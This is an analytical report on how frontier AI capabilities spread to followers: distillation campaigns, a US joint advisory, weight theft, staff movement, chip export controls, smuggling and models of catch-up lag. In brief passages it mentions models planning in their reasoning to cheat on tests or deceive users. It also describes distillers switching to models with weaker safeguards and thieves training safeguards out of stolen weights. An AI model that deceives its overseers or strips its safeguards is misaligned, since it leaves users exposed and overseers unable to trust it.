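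The exchanges also served different purposes. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train three generations of Qwen models, and also used Claude to help build its research software. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work and kept at least some of the answers for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning that it had already collected. Only some of the exchanges can have become training data, and nobody outside these companies knows how many.

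The copied data was probably enough for distillation. Interconnects estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, assuming each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Epoch AI reports that about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1. A student model's quality therefore depends more on how its developer selects and uses answers than on collecting another hundred million exchanges.

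Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders have not been able to repeat that work. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, labels the counts as unverified allegations by the provider. Anthropic sells the product that it says others copied, and it supports controls on chip exports to China. In February it argued that distillation explains much of the Chinese progress that critics cite as proof that the controls have failed. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation of their models, so the practice is probably real, but they share Anthropic's interest in presenting it as serious.

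### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

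The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies thought the data worth considerable effort, but determining how good their models would have been without it requires comparing models trained with and without the copied data.

Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but then the distillation dates would be wrong.

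The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in mid-July, so that data can have influenced only the final weeks of training. Anthropic's account, published the same month, mostly describes copying from its Opus models and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the Mythos class. The accusation could still be true, since the agencies may have intelligence they did not publish, but these problems make the advisory weak evidence for anything as specific as how a particular model became good.

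### The Chinese reply

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day. A spokesperson called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of double standards, because American companies distil Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

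American companies do learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, describes a Western developer learning from a Chinese open-weight model and notes that it could do so legally, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models' outputs. The ministry's reply criticises the American companies' regional restrictions as unfair but does not discuss the fraudulent accounts. The two governments therefore disagree partly about what happened and partly about whether a company that sells answers may restrict how its customers use them.

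### How much distillation explains

Independent researchers mostly think that distillation helps followers substantially but is not the main reason for their progress. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February would have a negligible effect, while those attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. He did not consider distillation crucial or expect its effect on followers' lag to be easy to measure.

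Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation probably lets a follower reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, and saves more if the follower cares about only a few skills. The Chinese developers in question had about a tenth of the leaders' compute, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation reduces the compute needed tenfold. If a follower needed ten times its present compute and distillation cut that to a third, it would still need more than three times the compute it has.

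At Woodward and Rogoyski's rate of algorithmic progress, which halves the compute needed every eight months, a threefold compute saving is worth roughly 13 months (8 × log<sub>2</sub> 3) of waiting for better algorithms. A follower whose chip supply also doubled every eight months would save about half that time. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that distillation reduces the compute needed for all of training. On these estimates, cutting off distillation completely might lengthen a follower's lag by months, but probably not by years.

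The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also rejects the view that Chinese progress would stop without access to American models. It describes data from a stronger model as an excellent way to start a student model off on reasoning, but far from the main driver of progress. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan pointed to work that Chinese developers have published and American researchers recognise as original.

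The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* disagrees and calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. It relies on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how to distil advanced reasoning, some of them by researchers with military ties. These papers are good evidence of intent and skill, but weaker evidence of how much distillation contributed to Qwen or Kimi.

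The timing of Chinese progress gives little support to the strongest version of the American claim, that copying was the core of that progress. A chart that SCSP reproduces shows the Chinese gap on Epoch AI's index shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then growing to about nine by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so much of the catching-up came before the copying they describe, and the gap grew while the copying continued. However, earlier distillation may have gone unreported, and the gap might have grown more without the later campaigns.

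### Blocking distillation

Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use, bans groups of accounts it can link to one organisation, and sometimes requires users to prove their identity. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes transcripts less useful for training. Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities because of the model's safeguards. Z.ai's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. One company's safeguards therefore do little to stop others from copying a skill if another company offers a similar model with weaker safeguards.

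Banning accounts also can't stop the sale of transcripts. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it could obtain training data without opening an account. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, but a legitimate customer wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing why. American law offers little protection, because existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

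According to Interconnects, fully preventing distillation is almost impossible as long as companies sell broad access to their best models. A developer can instead keep a model in-house or offer it only to selected customers. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

### Theft of weights and code

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model instead of an imitation, and can remove its safeguards by further training. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribery and physical break-ins. It also defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

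| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states' routine operations | 100 experts, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

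RAND judged that no company could reach SL5 without help from a government's security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it explicitly excluded the most sophisticated state attackers from the threats its new measures were meant to stop. A government that regarded AGI as a military necessity would be that kind of attacker. Keeping methods secret wouldn't prevent the theft, because a thief can copy a model without understanding how it works.

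Limiting how fast data can leave a building is a useful defence because model weights are so large. A terabyte file takes about three months to send at one megabit a second, and a security team may notice in that time. But answers to customers also have to leave the building, so a company with a popular model needs a separate route for them. Security also slows research, since engineers work faster when they can open whatever files they need.

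The best case proven in court concerns code and designs. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Beginning in May 2022, he copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers, and he founded a company in China while still working for Google. Google did not catch him until December 2023. The jury did not have to decide whether anyone had used the files to build a competing system, which would have been difficult without Google's chips.

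In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone leaked them online for anyone to download. Meta could not recall these copies. The weights were hardly secret, though, since hundreds of outsiders already had them, and companies guard their best models far more closely.

The United States may also steal from Chinese AI companies. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) reports that China protested in September after Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, said that Chinese AI companies were legitimate targets for espionage. A leader that wants to protect its weights from theft therefore has to guard against several capable intelligence services, including those of countries that condemn theft by others.

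### Departing staff

An engineer who changes employers takes along unwritten knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed and which warning signs to look for in a long training run. This saves the new employer from repeating expensive failures. Anthropic is the clearest example. Dario Amodei and several colleagues, some of whom had helped build GPT-3, left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021. It released Claude in March 2023, and its models now alternate with OpenAI's at the top of many tests. The founders also needed billions of dollars for compute, so their knowledge was only part of what let them catch up.

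In 2025, Meta tried to buy the same kind of knowledge by hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with very large pay offers. Its Muse Spark model came close to the frontier the following April. Meta had also spent heavily on data centres and changed its research leadership, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the new staff.

A developer can punish the theft of files, but California, where most leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Google DeepMind has used such agreements in Britain to keep some departing researchers away from rivals for up to a year, according to a 2025 Business Insider report. Methods change quickly, so much of what a researcher knows is obsolete after a year away.

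Developers more often rely on pay to keep researchers from taking methods to competitors. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. It also notes that researchers move in both directions between smaller and larger developers. Staff movement therefore spreads methods among all the leading companies without clearly favouring those that are behind.

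### Publication

Until recently, developers published much of what their rivals needed. Google researchers published the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build its first GPT model a year later. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size, the composition of its training data and many details of its training. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld all of these, along with the hardware and the amount of compute, citing competition and safety.

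Other companies also began to disclose less. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying generative AI papers it considered strategically important by six months. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although the project changed some of its questions in between.

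Secrecy has made the leaders' newest methods harder to learn, but a company can't stop others from publishing theirs. DeepSeek published efficient techniques for reducing the memory a running model needs and for reinforcement learning, and rich companies could adopt them as easily as poor ones. The Chinese developers that publish their weights often also explain how they trained their models. A leader that publishes nothing can therefore learn from its followers while they learn little from it, which may lengthen its lead slightly.

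### Rediscovery

A rival that knows a method works can spend its money on finding that method instead of spreading it over many ideas that might all fail. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes with remarkable accuracy, but it did not publish the full method until July 2021. By then, about seven months after the first results, a small academic team had come fairly close to matching it.

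Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The company disclosed that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it reasoned for longer, but hid the reasoning itself. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model about ten weeks later and published R1 four months after OpenAI's preview. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that R1 took a tenth as much compute to train as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

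The R1 case also shows how hard it is to tell copying, rediscovery and publication apart. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' outputs. DeepSeek published a version of R1 that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, which shows that the method can work without distilling another model's reasoning. DeepSeek may have relied on copying or rediscovery, but its rivals could repeat the method from its published paper.

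Selling a product reveals that it can be built, but rivals still need time to build their own. Epoch AI points out that even a rival that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run. The leader keeps working meanwhile, so it retains some lead even if its methods are fully disclosed, unless a rival already has a suitable model that needs only a little more training.

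### Hidden projects and outside checks

A large AGI project would be hard to hide completely. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and still kept its purpose secret from most of the public, but not from Soviet intelligence. An AI project needs far fewer people, but its power lines and cooling equipment are easy to see on satellite images. A rival government would probably know that the project existed and roughly how much compute it had.

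Satellite images do not show what the chips are doing. A data centre can serve customers in the morning and train an unreleased model in the afternoon. A company that already runs data centres could therefore keep an AGI secret more easily than a government could hide a new project. Rumours would still be likely, since many employees would have to know. Reuters reported on a reasoning project at OpenAI called Q\* in November 2023, ten months before the company released o1. Rivals could learn from the report that OpenAI was excited about something, but very little about how to build it.

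Measures that keep methods from rivals also keep them from people who want to check whether a model is safe. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that companies may use their most capable systems internally for long periods while outsiders know nothing about the risks. Employees may be the only ones who can raise the alarm, and confidentiality agreements can discourage them. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it, and it dropped the practice only after the press reported it.

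Hiding a model's reasoning has a similar drawback. A model's chain of thought can reveal that it is planning to cheat on a test or deceive a user, and outside researchers who see only a summary cannot tell what it leaves out. Interconnects reports that Google probably hid Gemini's full reasoning because it feared distillation, although researchers had been using that reasoning in their work.

The outside evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh propose would reduce this problem if developers also showed them full reasoning records. But each added evaluator is another person a spy could bribe or a rival could hire, so a company worried about theft has a reason to use few of them. If the company also chooses the evaluators and decides what they may publish, outsiders have little way of knowing whether the checks were any good.

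## Control of compute and chip exports

A competitor that has stolen a model's weights, or worked out how its developer trained it, still needs chips to use either. Chips are the easiest part of AGI to withhold because they are physical and rival, meaning that one developer's use of a chip leaves less of it for others. The best chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and someone has to make, sell and ship each one.

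Very few companies can make the chips used to train advanced AI. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Their high-bandwidth memory comes almost entirely from three suppliers in South Korea and the United States. American law covers most of this supply chain, because the Department of Commerce claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the compute used to develop and run frontier systems. Most other countries are therefore short of chips regardless of American policy, and American export controls mainly target China.

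### From the first controls to the H200

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* compares the export rules to the American tax code, because they are complex and the government keeps changing them. These are the main steps:

| Date | American policy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which fell just below the limits |
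| October 2023 | Lower limits, covering more countries and Chinese companies' foreign offices | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing system | It never took effect |
| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | Sales could resume three months later |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Many approvals, few early deliveries |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access and for five more countries | In force |

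The A800 and H800 had slower connections to other chips than the versions Nvidia sold elsewhere, but they calculated just as fast. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The H20 has only about 15% of the processing power of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip from 2022, which makes it poor for training. But its memory is faster, and because a model's speed in writing answers depends heavily on memory, the H20 is good for running models. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how the Trump administration stopped the H20's sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July.

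The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the most ambitious attempt at exclusion. It would have let 18 close allies buy advanced chips freely, capped how many most other countries could import, and kept the ban on sales to China and other embargoed countries. It also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025, days before the framework was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rules, but it did not formally rescind them until November 2026. Between the announcement and the rescission, according to Reuters, data centres multiplied in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent them.

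In December 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the Commerce Department set the following month. Shipments could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, an American laboratory had to test the chips, and chips passing through the United States on their way to China were subject to a 25% tariff.

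### Approvals and deliveries

Approvals under this policy are a poor measure of how many chips China received. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that the government had approved more than 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) dates these approvals to between December 2025 and May 2026, with 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. But Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong.

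Deliveries then increased, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the three months to 25 October 2026. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Beijing had meanwhile restricted H200 imports to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because that many H200s would cost well over $10 billion. Either buyers paid for most of them in other quarters or the count is wrong.

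China, the target of the controls, was partly responsible for the exclusion in this case. Its government turned away chips that Chinese developers wanted and the US had agreed to sell.

### The position in December 2026

The newest control is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule closes a gap that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) dates to the middle of the decade, when Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them abroad.

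The rule measures compute by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

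A developer could still do useful work below this limit. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which 750 similar chips would complete in about five months. A developer could not train a late-2026 frontier model with that many chips, but it could train something like the best Chinese model of two years earlier. It could also rent 750 chips at each of several unconnected sites. This would help little with a single large training run, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but it would work well for answering customers' queries, because each site can run its own copies of a model.

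The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule removes the Diffusion Framework's control on model weights.

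The legal basis for the US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power to control remote access. Lawmakers were again promoting the bill in November, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such access, which could expose companies to penalties for rentals they believed were legal.

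Three other bills are closer to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had put all three in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent the bills needed agreed to include them in the final text, which both chambers still had to pass.

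- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or monitoring inventory.
- The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and impose American controls on their companies if negotiations failed.

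Industry groups had objected that location tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. Nvidia weakened that objection that same week by announcing that it would require many foreign cloud customers to adopt software that can show where its chips are.

### The two countries' compute

Analysts compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, usually by dividing a chip's peak speed by an H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This method ignores differences in memory and in the connections between chips, so it overstates the performance of chips that have high peak speeds but are hard to use together.

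ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, counting legal shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity. A second ChinaTalk article estimates 2.8 million based on the workloads that Chinese AI companies run, but its author admits to a lot of guessing, so the close match may be luck. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts total sales of the main American companies' chips from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. China's compute is therefore roughly a tenth to a seventh of that total.

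The gap between the United States and China could be wider in new chips than in existing ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or illegally. Chips have reached China both ways, so the real ratio is smaller, but the estimate shows how much China depends on imports.

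### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers have supplied a large part of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally by the end of 2025. The low end comes from chips already identified as diverted or missing in court cases and news reports. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year.

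Trade statistics offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro with diverting about $2.5 billion of equipment to China. If the charge is true, one group diverted an amount comparable to the entire $3.2 billion gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures.

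Smuggling on this scale shows that many chips get past the controls, but the controls may still have some effect. Smugglers charge more, buyers get no technical support, and it is hard to assemble tens of thousands of identical chips in one place unnoticed. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI considers it unlikely that smuggled chips could add up to the millions that China would need to approach the American cloud companies.

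Renting could have closed much more of the gap. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents could be rented commercially, more than three times all the compute in ChinaTalk's count. Chinese companies used only part of that capacity because they had to outbid other customers for it, but until November 2026 they faced no clear legal limit on how much they could rent.

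### Chinese chips

Opponents argue that the controls have created a competitor. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. He sees the same thing happening with chips. His best evidence is that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while American companies lost market share.

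Supporters of the controls measure computing power instead of counting chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites data showing that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the US total of 6.89 million.

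These figures conflict less than the argument suggests. If each of the 572,000 chips Huawei shipped in half a year had between an eighth and a fifth of a B300's power, together they would equal about 72,000 to 114,000 B300s. At that pace, Huawei would finish 2026 at or above the top of the think tank's range, but still with only 2% to 3% of American output. Its shipments slightly less than doubled in a year, while Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Huawei's share of that computing power therefore fell, unless its average chip also became at least a third more powerful.

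It is harder to say how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. The controls gave Chinese companies an urgent reason to buy domestic chips that they had previously avoided. But Beijing would probably have promoted domestic chips anyway. It set up its main state semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the first controls, and it restricted H200 imports when Washington was willing to sell. The satellite comparison is also imperfect, because European companies could already build good satellites in 1998, whereas Huawei depends on Chinese factories that lack the best chipmaking machines and appear to be short of advanced memory.

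The former congressman also argues that lost sales deprive American companies of research money. This argument is weak while advanced chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the chips that China doesn't get to other buyers. It would become stronger if supply caught up with demand, or if Chinese chips became good enough to compete in other countries.

### What Chinese developers report

Chinese developers have generally described compute as their main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower general knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers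 took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

These developers' accounts fit the estimates of compute, although the developers have an obvious reason to blame a chip shortage, since they are behind and want to buy more chips. Comparisons of finished models miss the problem Lin complained about. Developers who are short of chips may match recent models but have too few chips left to test ideas for the next ones.

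### The access and performance effects

Chip controls also have to contend with falling requirements. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability takes, and better chips reduce its price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two trends. A developer that invests *i* dollars in training gets *b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*) operations, where *f*<sub>h</sub> depends on hardware prices. Its algorithms then turn those operations into performance *p*:

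*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*) = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)).

Both functions rise over time. As they do, a given performance requires less investment, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A given investment also buys higher performance, which they call the *performance effect*, and this helps the largest spender as much as anyone. In their example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then people with only $5 could afford that accuracy, but people with $1,000 could do something much better.

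So followers can eventually reach every capability, while the leader still reaches each new one first. Pilz and colleagues note that the leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer brings a useful improvement. But a small advantage can be worth a lot where models compete directly, as in financial trading. Leaders can also widen the gap by increasing their spending faster than others or by keeping their best algorithms secret, which denies followers the full access effect.

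For AGI, it matters whether the goal is to keep others from building it or to stay ahead of them. The access effect implies that a follower will eventually be able to train an AGI like the leader's first. The performance effect implies that the leader will have a stronger system by then, unless it has chosen to stop development.

### How long a follower has to wait

Suppose a leader reaches some capability today, and a follower has 1/*R* of the leader's compute. If efficiency rises by a factor *E* each year and the follower's compute by a factor *G*, the follower reaches the same capability after

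*t* = log *R* / log(*EG*) years.

With a tenth of the leader's compute (*R* = 10) and no growth (*G* = 1), the wait is 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, 1.3 years if it rises sixfold and 0.6 years if it rises sixtyfold. More chips shorten it:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Follower's compute stays constant | Doubles each year | Grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 15 months | 14 months |
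| 6 times | 15 months | 11 months | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The last column uses Epoch AI's growth rate for the computing power of chips sold worldwide. When efficiency rises slowly, growth in the follower's compute makes a big difference. When efficiency rises sixtyfold, compute growth hardly matters, and chip controls would hardly matter either.

The three rates come from very different kinds of evidence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the lowest, based on over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict the next word of a text. The compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. If the follower's compute doesn't grow, that range alone puts its wait between 17 and 47 months. The study also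 leaves out most of what developers now do after a model has learned to predict text, such as reinforcement learning.

The estimate of roughly sixfold comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which put many benchmarks on one scale. It covers skills that people care about more than next-word prediction, but depends on estimates of training compute, which many developers no longer disclose. The sixtyfold figure comes from Aaron Scher's informal analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates how much less compute later models needed to match earlier models' scores. Developers of later models can train on earlier models' outputs and use published methods, so this rate includes gains from copying. That makes it the most relevant rate for a developer trying to catch up, though it is also the least certain.

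The examples in Pilz and colleagues are closer to the low end. The image classifier's cost fell by a factor of 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that, a drop by a factor of 3.2 a year. Both rates reflect cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

### Comparing the calculation with measured lags

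Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and Epoch AI put the Chinese developers' compute at about a tenth of the leaders'. If efficiency triples and compute grows 2.5-fold each year, the formula predicts a lag of 14 months, twice the measured one. Distillation could explain the difference, since the threefold saving in compute considered earlier would lower *R* from 10 to 3.3 and the predicted lag to seven months. This match may be a coincidence, since a sixfold annual gain in efficiency with a slightly smaller saving from distillation would fit just as well. The formula also assumes that both developers use the same share of their compute for training, but a leader may use a much larger share for experiments and serving customers.

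With the same rates, the formula can roughly estimate how much chip controls delay a follower. Halving the follower's compute once delays it by about four months. Without smuggling, China would have had about a third less compute at the end of 2025, which would have lengthened its lag by a little over two months. If all 879,000 approved chips had arrived, they would have raised ChinaTalk's total by about a third and shortened the lag by less than two months.

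Controls achieve more if they stop the follower's compute from growing. If a leader's compute grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency triples each year, a follower that starts with a tenth of the compute and grows at the same pace stays 14 months behind indefinitely. If the follower's compute is frozen, it matches the leader's present model in 2.1 years. It matches the model the leader builds a year from now 2.9 years after that model is built, and for the next year's model the lag is 3.8 years. Strict controls could therefore lengthen the lag by about ten months for every year they hold.

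Nothing like this has happened so far. Measured lags have varied by only a few months for most of the four years since the first controls. Chinese developers bought H800s before October 2023 and later used smuggled and rented chips, so their compute kept growing. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether well-enforced controls would work. Leaky controls probably delayed Chinese developers by months. The rule of November 2026 and the pending bills, if the government enforces them, will probably be the first test of a freeze. Huawei's progress will limit how long such a freeze can last.

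### Running many copies

A rough calculation shows how far a shortage of chips would limit a follower that had trained or stolen an AGI. Training a typical language model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, and generating one token takes about 2*N*. The compute for one training run could therefore generate

6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D* tokens.

If a leading developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could in theory generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 450 billion a day. A copy of the model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million a day, so the chips could run about 100,000 copies. Chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training, and at a tenth of the efficiency they could run about 10,000.

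A follower with a tenth of the chips could run about 1,000 copies of that model. If it waits until better algorithms let it train a smaller model of equal ability, each copy needs less compute, but the leader can use the same algorithms and so can still run ten times as many copies. If the leader's compute grew by a factor of 2.5 each year during a wait of 2.1 years while the follower's stayed constant, the leader could run 68 times as many.

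This severely limits a follower in anything that depends on the total amount of work, such as automating a large part of an economy. In research the handicap is smaller than one would expect from the ratio, because 10,000 copies working on the same problem will repeat much of each other's work. But AI researchers also need compute for their experiments, and a follower that is short of chips has to run fewer copies to free up compute for them.

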